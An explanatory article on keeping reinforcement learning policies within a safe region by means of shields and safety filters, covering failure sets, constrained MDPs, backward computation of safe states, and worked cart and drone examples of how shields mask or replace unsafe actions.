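# Keeping a reinforcement learning policy inside a safe region by transforming the policy: shields, safety filters and safe policy improvement

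## What it means to keep a learned policy inside a safe region

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Training produces a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation. Such policies play Go, drive cars and steer robots, but training for reward does not guarantee which situations they will get into. The methods described here add a safety guarantee separately by changing a policy, whatever its quality and origin, so that the agent stays in states from which it can still avoid disaster. They usually do this by blocking or replacing some of the policy's actions. Computer scientists mostly call the mechanism a shield, and control engineers call it a safety filter.

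### States, actions and policies

The standard mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a package in a windy city without hitting a building. (The numbers below are invented.) A *state*, s, is a complete description of the situation, here the cell of a grid map that the drone occupies. An *action*, a, is a move available to the agent, here north, east, south or west. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Next to a building, with the wind blowing towards it, "north" might take the drone north with probability 0.95 and into the wall with probability 0.05. The *reward* r(s, a) is a number that the agent receives after each action, say 100 for delivering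 the package and −1 for every time step, so that a slower delivery earns less total reward.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the drone's speed affects where it ends up, the state has to include speed.

A *policy*, π, assigns to each history of states and actions a probability distribution over the actions available next. A memoryless policy depends only on the latest state ("in this cell, go east"), and a deterministic one always gives a single action probability 1. Under a policy, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of the choices and transitions along it. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which a transition of probability 0.7 is followed by a choice of probability 0.4 and a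 transition of probability 0.5, so the path has probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14.

The *discounted return* of a path is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 five steps ahead adds about 59 to the return. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

### The failure set

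The *failure set*, F, contains the states that the agent must never enter, such as the grid cells with a building in them. Some rules concern sequences of states instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. A designer can express this rule as a failure set by adding a small monitor to the state, here a timer that starts when the valve opens. Closing the valve too early then moves the combined system into a failure state. Goodall and colleagues explain that a monitor with finitely many states is enough for every rule in the safety fragment of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. "The drone eventually arrives" is not such a rule, because no finite stretch of flight can prove that the drone has broken it.

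To stay out of F, an agent must also avoid states from which entering F is unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge because past a certain point every action takes it over. The *safe region* therefore contains only the states from which the agent can avoid F forever. Working out which states those are requires a model of the dynamics.

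### Why a penalty does not keep the agent out

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* divides the field's methods into those that adjust the reward, those that add a second cost signal, and those that block unsafe actions at runtime. Adjusting the reward is the obvious first approach.

Suppose the drone can choose between two routes. The long one takes 20 steps and never ends in a crash, for a return of 100 − 20 = 80 without discounting. The short one passes between two buildings, takes 5 steps and ends in a crash on 3 flights in 100. If the penalty for a crash is w, the expected return of the short route is 97 − 0.03w − 5, or 92 − 0.03w. With w = 100 that is 89, so an agent that has learned its task perfectly will take the short route and will sometimes crash. The long route has the higher expected return only when w exceeds 400. If the crash rate were 1 in 100, w would have to exceed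 1,400.

A designer who does not know the crash rate cannot work out the threshold. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) point out that no straightforward relation links the size of the penalty to the probability of staying safe, and that overly large weights can produce policies that are safe because they never reach the goal. In the example, suppose the long route ends in a crash on 1 flight in 200. Its return falls to 79.5 − 0.005w, and once w passes 19,900 the best policy is to sit at the depot for 20 steps and collect −20.

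*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result for a simulated drone. The drone trained on a grid where the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course in each cell, and its reward included a penalty for violating safety. Without a shield, it learned the shortest and narrowest path, past the buildings, at a relatively high risk of collision.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021), however, proves that any large enough penalty makes the optimal controllers safe. A penalty is large enough if it makes states outside the viability kernel, control theory's name for the safe region, less attractive than states inside it. But an agent partway through training has not found an optimal controller, and a neural network may only ever approximate one, so even a large enough penalty gives little assurance that the policy actually running is safe.

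### Why a budget does not either

A *constrained MDP* keeps reward and harm apart. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and treat it as the standard formulation. Beside the reward there is a cost c(s, a) with its own discount factor γ_c, and the agent maximises its expected return subject to

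E[c₀ + γ_c c₁ + γ_c² c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Let the cost be 1 when the drone crashes, which ends the flight, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the left-hand side is then the probability of a crash, and a budget of d = 0.01 allows an average of one crash per hundred flights. With the crash penalty removed from the reward, the short route earns 92 and the long one 80, so the optimal policy takes the short route as often as the budget allows, which is one flight in three, chosen at random. This policy earns 84 on average and has a crash probability of exactly 0.01. It satisfies the constraint even though it crashes about 100 times in 10,000 deliveries.

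Discounting weakens the budget further. With γ_c = 0.99, a collision certain to happen at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the discounted cost, which is under the limit of 0.01. Goodall and colleagues warn that a policy can lower its discounted cost by pushing its violations far into the future, without ever respecting the rule.

In theory, a budget of zero closes both loopholes, since an expected cost of zero rules out every failure that has positive probability. In practice, it is hard to get a learning algorithm to satisfy that budget. Primal-dual methods, a common choice, raise the weight on the cost when the policy is over budget and lower it when the policy is under budget. According to Goodall and colleagues, these methods often violate the constraint heavily during training, as the policy moves in and out of the permitted set.

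Budgets suit harms that add up. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. Only the total matters there, whereas a single collision is already a failure.

### A requirement on the whole trajectory

For failures of the second sort, the requirement has to cover the trajectory from beginning to end. Paternain and colleagues call a policy (1 − δ)-safe when, in the notation used here,

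P(s_t ∉ F for every t ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0, the agent stays out of the failure set F with probability 1. A positive δ is the risk threshold, the largest probability of entering F that the designer accepts. The condition applies to all time steps jointly, which is much stricter than applying it to each step separately. For example, a policy that is outside F with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps, independently, avoids F at all 100 steps with probability 0.37.

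Some formulations lie in between. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one in which the accumulated cost must not exceed a threshold with probability 1, not just on average. Every run may still accumulate cost up to that threshold. If the threshold is zero and every failure has a cost, the constraint also requires that the policy never fail.

A cost limit can also be strict enough to imply the trajectory requirement. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how for episodes of fixed length. Without discounting, if the expected number of time steps spent in F is at most δ, then the probability of entering F at all is also at most δ. The converse is false, so replacing the requirement with this kind of cost limit rules out some acceptable policies. For example, a policy that enters F in 1 episode out of 200 and then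 stays there for ten steps has a failure probability of 0.005, which is below δ = 0.01. But its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, so the cost limit would reject it.

### Policy transformations

A *policy transformation* is a map T that takes any policy and returns another policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes shields in these terms, and the definition here follows it. A shield in that paper is a function that takes the history so far and the policy's proposed probability distribution over actions, and returns the distribution the agent will use. Applying the function at every step turns the policy π into a new policy T(π).

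Suppose the drone's policy proposes north with probability 0.5, east with 0.3 and west with 0.2, and north is unsafe. The simplest shield in the paper removes north and rescales the other probabilities to 0.6 for east and 0.4 for west. If the policy had assigned zero probability to every safe action, the shield would have chosen uniformly among the safe actions.

The shield uses only the history and the currently proposed action, and has no information about what the policy would do in states the agent has not reached. The same shield therefore works with any policy, including one that changes as it learns, and a single guarantee can cover all policies.

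A policy transformation T could return every policy unchanged, which guarantees nothing, or replace every policy with "stay at the depot", which prevents all collisions but makes the learning pointless. Heck and colleagues therefore use two properties. *Strong safety* means that T(π) meets the safety requirement for every policy π. *Strong permissiveness* means that T(π) = π whenever π already meets that requirement.

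### Two meanings of "safe"

In work on shields, "safe" limits which states the agent visits. In *safe policy improvement*, the word limits how far the return may fall below that of an existing policy, the baseline. These methods use data recorded while the baseline was in use to compute a new policy that, with high probability, earns no less than the baseline, up to a stated error. This guarantee need not involve the failure set.

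The two delivery routes show that neither property implies the other. Suppose the crash penalty is again 100 and the baseline flies the long route, which returns 80 with no crashes. A new policy that flies the short route returns 89, so it is a safe improvement on the baseline, yet it crashes on 3 flights in 100. A policy that keeps the drone at the depot is certain to stay out of the failure set, but it returns −20, which is 100 less than the baseline. With a crash penalty above 400, the short route would return less than the long one, but safety would again depend entirely on choosing the penalty correctly.

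### Where the idea comes from

The idea of supervising a controller that is not fully trusted predates its use in reinforcement learning. Ramadge and Wonham's 1987 paper *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* studied a supervisor that can disable some events in a process but cannot force any to happen. They reduced deciding whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable set of legal event sequences, which is similar to finding the largest safe region.

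Control engineers developed a similar idea for practical use. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described Simplex, a software design for replacing a controller while the plant keeps running, and applied it to a plasma deposition system of the kind used in semiconductor manufacturing. A sophisticated but unverified controller normally runs the plant. A switch hands control to a simple, verified fallback controller when the plant is about to leave the states from which the fallback could still recover. Crenshaw (2008), summarising a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the sophisticated one.

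The word "shield" comes from *Shield Synthesis* (2015), in which Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues generated the supervising component automatically from a formal specification. They worked on reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs, and their tests included two hardware benchmarks. They expected the approach to scale because the critical properties of even a complex system tend to be few and relatively easy to specify.

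Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to learning agents in August 2017. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method, justified speculative control, which uses a theorem prover for verification. They published it in 2018. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* dates the first work on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018, presumably going by formal publication.

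## Working out which states are safe to be in

A shield can keep an agent in the safe region only if its designer has first worked out which states belong there. To do this, the designer has to find the states where the agent has not failed yet but is bound to. For example, a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so one that flies into a valley too narrow to turn in and too steep to climb out of will crash, even if it is still in clear air. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) calls this an *inevitable collision state*, meaning a state from which every path the aircraft can physically fly eventually passes through a forbidden state.

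A smaller example can be worked out entirely by hand. A cart runs along cells 0 to 9 of a track, with a cliff at cell 10. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step the cart changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, within those limits, and then moves forward by the new speed. A state is a pair (cell, speed), which gives 40 states on the track, and the cart fails if it reaches cell 10 or beyond.

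In state (7, 3) the cart is three cells short of the cliff. If it brakes, it moves two cells and arrives in (9, 2). If it brakes again, it moves one more cell and goes over the edge. A shield that only blocked actions leading straight over the cliff would let the cart enter (7, 3), where braking can no longer stop it in time.

### Working backwards from failure

The standard algorithm starts from the failure set and works backwards. It treats the environment as an opponent: the agent commits to an action, and the environment then picks the worst possible outcome for the agent. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this as deleting the probabilities from a Markov decision process and letting a second player choose among the outcomes. The result is a *safety game*, in which one player tries to stay out of a set of states forever. According to the textbook *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow,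 Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023), infinite games of this kind first appeared in the study of automata and logic and later became important for verifying programs.

The algorithm builds up a set D of doomed states:

1. Let D be the failure set F.
2. Find every state outside D from which each available action can lead into D, meaning that at least one of the action's possible outcomes lies in D.
3. Add these states to D.
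4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing. The states outside D are the safe region.

Each of the cart's actions has a single outcome. In round one, the algorithm marks (8, 3), (9, 3) and (9, 2), because even braking takes the cart over the cliff from there. In round two, it marks (7, 3), where braking leads to (9, 2) and keeping the speed leads to cell 10. In round three, it finds no new states to mark. For instance, (6, 3) stays unmarked because the cart can brake to (8, 2), then to (9, 1), and then stop in cell 9. The table gives the round in which the algorithm marks each state, with a dot for the 36 states it never marks.

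| Speed | Cell 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 |
| 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 0 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |

A direct calculation confirms the table. A cart that brakes from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 cells before it stops, so the safe states are those in which the cell number plus v(v − 1)/2 is at most 9.

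An action can be unsafe even in a safe state. In (4, 3), the cart has to brake, because keeping its speed would take it to the unsafe state (7, 3). In (3, 3), it may keep its speed, because (6, 3) is safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as safe if every state that can follow it lies in the safe region. A shield can then mask the other actions.

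### Why the agent can stay there

Every state in the safe region W has at least one action that leads only to states in W, because the algorithm would have added the state to D if all its actions could lead into D. An agent that starts in W and takes such an action at every step stays in W forever, whatever the environment does. W contains no failure state, because D contained all of F from the start.

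W is also as large as it can be. Suppose the algorithm added a state to D in round k. Whatever the agent does there, the environment has a reply that leads either into F or to a state added in an earlier round, so the agent reaches F after at most k such replies. Therefore no policy can guarantee safety from a state in D, even if it remembers the whole history or chooses its actions at random.

The same argument shows that deleting the probabilities does not change which states are safe when the designer accepts no risk. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in a finite model. From a state added in round k, chance produces the opponent's fatal replies with probability at least pᵏ. This is positive, so no policy avoids F with probability 1 from that state. At a risk threshold of zero, an outcome with probability one in a billion therefore counts as much as a likely one.

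The probabilities still matter for the reward. Oh and colleagues recommend using both views in one model, where the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that avoid failure in the worst case. A delivery drone could then plan for the usual wind when choosing how fast to fly, while staying in a region that is safe in every wind in the model.

### What the computation costs

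A simple program would recheck the whole model in every round. A faster one keeps a count, for each state, of the actions that cannot yet lead into D. When a state enters D, the program follows the transitions into it backwards, removes each action that has just become unsafe, and lowers the count of the state where that action starts. A state whose count reaches zero also enters D. The program processes each transition only once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives this running time as O(m), where m is the number of edges. The cart's graph has 100 edges, so this takes a computer almost no time.

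The difficulty is the size of the graph, which grows exponentially with the number of things it describes. Two carts on separate tracks, with 40 states each, have 1,600 joint states, and five such carts have more than 100 million. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that the best methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Everyday tools may handle far fewer. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe a Python library that computes shields for standard reinforcement learning software, and acknowledge that it works only for small state spaces because it stores every state individually.

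### When no state is safe

If a gust of wind can push the cart one extra cell on any step, even when the cart is standing still, round one marks seven states instead of three, including (9, 0), where the cart is parked in the last cell. Round two marks (8, 0), because a gust can push a cart parked there into (9, 0). The marking spreads back along the track until round ten marks the last two unmarked states, (0, 0) and (0, 1). Since the cart cannot reverse, ten gusts are enough to push it off the track from anywhere.

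No safe state remains, so no shield with an absolute guarantee exists for this cart. A better algorithm would not help, because the proof above covers every policy. The cart might not fall, since it falls from cell 0 only if enough gusts come, but none of its actions can prevent those gusts.

When no safe action exists, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises lowering the safety requirement if possible. An engineer may also be able to change the machine. Suppose the cart has brakes that hold it against the wind whenever its speed is 0, so gusts push it only while it is moving. Running the algorithm again then leaves 33 safe states. An absolute guarantee is possible again, but three states that were safe in still air are no longer safe.

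### Rules that extend over time

A rule of the form "never A after B" needs a monitor, like the timer for the valve. Suppose the cart is loaded with glass the first time it stops, and must never travel at speed 3 after that. The state (6, 3) is harmless if the cart is empty but breaks the rule if it is loaded, so no set of (cell, speed) pairs can express the rule.

In linear temporal logic the rule is G(stopped → G ¬fast), where G means "at every step from now on" and ¬ means "not". It belongs to the safety fragment, so a monitor with finitely many states is enough to check it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a deterministic finite automaton, a small machine that changes state as it reads a sequence. The automaton recognises exactly the *bad prefixes*, the opening stretches after which no continuation can satisfy the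 rule. For the glass it has three states, "empty", "loaded" and "broken". It moves from "empty" to "loaded" when the cart stops, and from "loaded" to "broken", where it stays, when the cart reaches speed 3.

The designer then combines the two models into one whose states are pairs (s, q), where s is the state of the cart and q the state of the automaton. When the cart moves to s′, the automaton reads the facts that hold in s′, such as "stopped" or "fast", and moves to its next state q′. The new failure set contains every pair in which q is "broken" or the cart has fallen from the cliff. The backward algorithm needs no change. In cart state (3, 2), an empty cart may now accelerate to (6, 3), but a loaded one may not.

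Timing rules can force the agent to act well before it reaches a limit. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. While the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could let in 6 litres before it may close again, which would bring the level to 100. The computed shield therefore does not let the valve open above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. These two thresholds are not in the specification but are computed by solving a game with 602 states.

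A combined model can have as many states as the product of its two parts' state counts, so a long memory can make it very large. For example, a rule that the drone must arrive within 30 minutes, timed in seconds, needs a timer with about 1,800 values, which can make the model about 1,800 times larger.

Automata can also limit the opponent. Suppose that, in all recorded runs, the cart meets at most one gust. A two-state automaton can express this limit by tracking whether the gust has come. Of the 40 cart states, 32 are safe before the gust and the original 36 are safe after it. The assumption restores most of the safe region, but the guarantee now depends on it. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins the game if the environment does something that the environment model excludes, so the agent doesn't have to prepare for events that the designer has ruled out. A second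 gust can therefore push the cart over the cliff without contradicting the theorem.

### Leaving things out of the model

The safety model can be much smaller than the model of the task. For the delivery drone, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* names the temperature and the destination as features that may be irrelevant to collisions. If the cart has a battery with 100 charge levels, its full model has 4,000 states. If the charge affects neither the motors nor the brakes, the designer can leave it out of the safety model, which then has only 40 states.

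Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give exact conditions for merging states in this way. In an ordinary Markov decision process, two states may become one abstract state if the same facts hold in both, the same actions are available in both, and each action has the same probability of leading to each abstract state. If the brakes weaken when the battery runs low, (8, 2) with a full battery and (8, 2) with an empty one fail the last condition, because braking has different effects in the two states. For a worst-case model, the last condition can be weaker and require only that each action can lead to the same abstract states.

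Even when the conditions fail, a designer can merge states and keep the guarantee, provided that the smaller model includes everything the real system can do. It may include more. Suppose there is no wind and the model records the cart's position only as a pair of cells, from 0–1 to 8–9. That leaves 20 abstract states. A cart in cells 8–9 at speed 2 might be in cell 9, where it would go over the cliff even if it braked, so the algorithm marks that abstract state as unsafe. It also marks cells 8–9 and cells 6–7 at speed 3. These three abstract states cover six real ones, including the four from which a fall is unavoidable. The shield still prevents every fall, but it also keeps the cart out of the other two states, (8, 2) and (6, 3), which are safe.

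Underestimating the gusts is dangerous. A designer who leaves them out will mark 36 states as safe, but the proof of their safety holds only in still air.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible given its model. It forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would lead to a violation with positive probability whatever the agent did afterwards. The real environment may be safer than that one, as it is for the cart in (8, 2). A more precise model can therefore give the agent more freedom, but it takes more work to build and has more states to store.

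Building the model is often the largest part of the work, and Pranger and Könighofer regard it as the main remaining obstacle now that software can compute and attach the shield. Someone has to decide which features matter to safety, describe their dynamics in a modelling language, and write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. If that function returns cell 6 when the cart is in cell 7, the shield will apply the rules for cell 6. To avoid building models by hand for experiments, Pranger and Könighofer created a set of grid worlds for which a program generates the safety models, but no such program exists for a warehouse or a street.

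### Opponent or probabilities

A worst-case model suits a designer who can list the possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind, but lacks the data to estimate how often each occurs. Its guarantee holds even if those frequencies change, as long as every disturbance that occurs is on the list.

How much a cautious safety model hurts performance depends on the task. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds, an agent has to reach a goal without being caught by another figure, which patrols a fixed route. The safety model leaves out the route and treats the figure as an opponent. This overstates the danger, but the shielded agent still quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture, while an unshielded agent was getting caught throughout training. By contrast, the windy-city drone in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* did worse with a shield that accepted no risk. It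 flew all the way round a building and ended with a lower reward than with shields that let it take a small risk between the buildings.

In the cart example, a worst-case model ignores how likely the gusts are. Suppose a gust comes on each step with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A cart parked in cell 9 for 100 steps then has about a 63% chance of falling. A cart parked in cell 0 falls only if at least ten gusts come in that time, a chance of about 1 in 13 million. The worst-case algorithm marks both states as doomed. A probabilistic model assigns them different risks, so a designer who accepts a small risk threshold can let the cart park in cell 0 and keep it out of cell 9.

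This requires reliable probabilities, and the second figure would be far too low if gusts came in clusters. It also requires a time limit, because if the cart stays parked in cell 0 indefinitely, the tenth gust will eventually come, and the probability of a fall is 1.

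## Changing the policy so that it cannot leave the region

The backward algorithm sorts the actions in every safe state into those that keep the agent in the safe region W and those that may take it out. A shield must block the unsafe ones. If the policy always picks a single action, the shield can replace that action with a safe one whenever it is unsafe. But most learning agents spread their probability over several actions, so the shield also needs a rule for reassigning the probability it removes from the unsafe ones.

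Suppose the cart is in cell 5 at speed 2. Accelerating would take it to (8, 3), where it can no longer stop before the cliff. Holding its speed would take it to (7, 2) and braking would take it to (6, 1), both of which are safe. The policy accelerates with probability 0.6, holds with 0.3 and brakes with 0.1. The shield therefore has to move the 0.6 probability of accelerating to the other two actions.

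### Where the removed probability goes

Let u(s) be the total probability that the policy π gives to unsafe actions in state s. The transformed policy π′ gives those actions probability 0, and gives each safe action a

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) + u(s) · β(a | s),

where β is a probability distribution over the safe actions. The common transformations differ only in their choice of β.

*Masking* removes the unsafe actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so β is proportional to π and the formula simplifies to π(a | s) / (1 − u(s)). *Replacement* substitutes the action of a fallback controller, so β gives that action probability 1. *Even spreading* gives every safe action the same share, so β is 1 divided by the number of safe actions.

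| Cart in cell 5 at speed 2 | Accelerate | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Replacement by braking | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Even spreading | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the safe actions, so the cart is still three times as likely to hold as to brake. It is equivalent to drawing actions from the original policy until a safe one comes up. Masking is also easy to build into a neural network that scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Setting the score of each unsafe action to minus infinity before the conversion produces exactly the masked policy.

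The weakness of masking is that it can magnify very small probabilities. Suppose the policy accelerates with probability 0.98, holds with 0.019 and brakes with 0.001. If masking rules out accelerating, the new policy holds 95% of the time, up from 1.9%. If the original policy gives the safe actions no probability at all, the formula divides by zero and the designer needs another rule, such as the uniform choice that Heck and colleagues use.

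Replacement needs the least computation, because the shield only has to check the proposed action and know one safe alternative. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a fallback controller is the only feasible option when there is too little time to work out the whole set of safe actions. For the cart, braking is safe in every safe state, since it leaves the cell number plus v(v − 1)/2 unchanged. The water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues has no such action, so the fallback has to depend on the water level, opening the valve when the tank is nearly empty and closing it when the tank is nearly full. Replacement can also be needlessly cautious. It makes the cart in the example brake 70% of the time, even though holding its speed would also have been safe.

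Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, prefer even spreading. If the shield always turns "accelerate" into "brake" while the agent is still learning, the two actions have identical results, and the agent has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. A random substitute makes the result of the unsafe action more variable, so they expect the agent will probably learn to avoid it. However, even spreading ignores how likely the policy was to choose each safe action. When accelerating is unsafe, a policy that accelerates with probability 0.9, holds with probability 0.1 and never brakes would brake 45% of the time after even spreading, and never after masking.

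Hunt and colleagues also warn that masking may interfere with training, because the agent's actions no longer come from the distribution it has learned. This is a problem when the learning algorithm doesn't account for the mask. Masked versions of learning algorithms avoid it by treating the rescaled distribution as the policy.

Experiments have not clearly shown which transformation works best. Krasowski and colleagues compared several on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. On the quadrotor, their main test, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than masking did. But most of these algorithms chose from a continuous range of actions, and for those "masking" meant shrinking the range, a method the researchers devised for the comparison, so the result is weak evidence about masking a short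 list of actions. Krasowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison by Ceusters and colleagues, on a power system, in which a fixed fallback did better than random substitutes.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by checking the chosen action and replacing it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues called these preemptive and post-posed shielding. More recently, researchers have called them pre-shielding and post-shielding.

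Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that can take such a list as input, which Q-learning does easily. Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and normally picks the action with the highest value. Suppose the estimates for the cart in (5, 2) are 50 for accelerating, 40 for holding and 10 for braking. The cart would accelerate without a shield, but accelerating is not on the list, so it holds instead, which is the best action allowed. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses Q-learning in this way.

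Krasowski and colleagues describe two more changes needed for deep Q-learning, which stores the estimates in a neural network. When the agent explores at random, it draws only from the safe actions. When it estimates the next state's value, it takes the maximum over the actions that are safe there, so its estimates never depend on actions that the shield would forbid. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly, also has a masked version. For algorithms without one, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that pre-shielding can be difficult to integrate. The shield must also find most of the safe actions quickly, because an agent cannot learn properly if it has only one or two verified actions to choose from.

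Post-shielding works with any learning algorithm and with a policy that has already been trained. The agent needs no information about the shield. But the shield receives only the action the agent proposes. If the agent proposes accelerating, the shield may make it brake even when the agent's second choice would have been to hold its speed.

To reduce this problem, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions. The shield takes the highest-ranked safe action and picks one outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe. With the ranking "accelerate, hold, brake", the cart holds its speed because accelerating is unsafe. The shield can also pick a safe action similar to the one the agent proposed. Engineers extend this idea to continuous actions by projecting the proposed action onto the nearest safe one.

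Both arrangements preserve the convergence of learning algorithms. If the shield's rule stays fixed, the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges to a solution on every such process also converges with the shield in place. For post-shielding, Alshiekh and colleagues add the condition that when the agent ranks no safe action, the shield must draw the substitute action from a probability distribution that does not change over time.

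### Strong safety and strong permissiveness

A policy is safe if, from a given starting state s₀, it enters the failure set F with probability 0. A policy transformation T satisfies strong safety if T(π) is safe for every policy π, and strong permissiveness if T(π) = π for every safe policy π. Two policies count as equal here if they agree on every history that can occur, since what a policy would do in other situations never affects the agent.

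Suppose the model is finite and s₀ lies in W. Let T block an action in a safe state exactly when the action can lead outside W, and let it distribute the removed probability over the safe actions using any β. Then T has both properties.

Strong safety follows because T(π) takes only safe actions, and an agent that starts in W and takes only safe actions never leaves W.

To prove strong permissiveness, suppose T changes a safe policy π at a history that π produces with probability q > 0. This can happen only if π takes some unsafe action there with probability c > 0. That action leads outside W with probability r > 0. From there, by the earlier argument, every policy enters F with probability at least pᵏ, where p is the smallest positive transition probability and k is the round in which the algorithm marked the state. So π fails with probability at least q · c · r · pᵏ > 0. This contradicts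 the assumption that π is safe, so T cannot have changed it there.

In still air, each of the cart's actions has only one possible outcome, so r and p are both 1. A policy that reaches (5, 2) on half its runs and accelerates there with probability 0.02 therefore falls off the cliff on at least 1% of its runs. Although this policy would rarely fail, it is unsafe, so the shield changes it.

No other choice of actions to block achieves both properties. If the shield allows an unsafe action in a state that the agent can reach without leaving W, some policy will reach that state and take the action. If the shield blocks a safe action in such a state, it interferes with a safe policy that takes the action and then stays in W. The choice of β affects neither property, so a designer can choose between even spreading, masking and replacement based only on their effect on reward and learning.

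A shield can keep a cart from going over the cliff even if the cart's original policy always accelerates. The cart starts at rest in cell 0 and passes through (1, 1), (3, 2) and (6, 3), and the shield does not intervene. Accelerating again would take it over the cliff, so the shield makes it brake to (8, 2), then to (9, 1), and then to a stop in (9, 0). From (6, 3) onwards, each state has only one safe action, so all three transformations give the same result.

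For even spreading, Hunt and colleagues prove a related result about rewards, treating the shield as part of the environment. A safe policy earns the same expected reward in the shielded environment as in the original one, and for every policy in the shielded environment there is a safe policy in the original that behaves identically and earns the same. The best policy under the shield therefore earns the same expected reward as the best safe policy without it, though the result doesn't guarantee that a particular learning algorithm will find that policy.

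Strong permissiveness protects only safe policies from being overruled, so a shield may overrule an unsafe one almost constantly. In one experiment by Heck and colleagues, an agent had to cross a corridor with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, it fell into the pit on 12.5% of its runs. The zero-risk shield left only 2% of the agent's choices unchanged. A shield can leave more choices unchanged if the designer accepts some risk, but Heck and colleagues prove that strong safety and strong permissiveness are then incompatible in some environments.

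### A check that needs no memory

The shield can check whether an action is safe using only the current state and the action. For the cart, it only checks that the current cell number plus v′(v′ + 1)/2 is at most 9, where v′ is the new speed. If actions with the same effect are counted once, the cart has 91 actions in its 36 safe states, and the shield blocks 15 of them. Rules that extend over time require some information about the past, such as whether the cart has already loaded the glass, but the monitor includes it in the state.

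The shield also requires no information about the policy, so the guarantee holds even if someone designed the policy to cause a crash.

Because the check is local, it stays fast as the model grows. In a Python implementation by Heck and colleagues, the zero-risk shield handled about 2,700 decisions per second in a model with 15 states and about 2,200 in one with 87,000, including the time to simulate the environment. Finding the safe region takes much more work, but the designer does that in advance.

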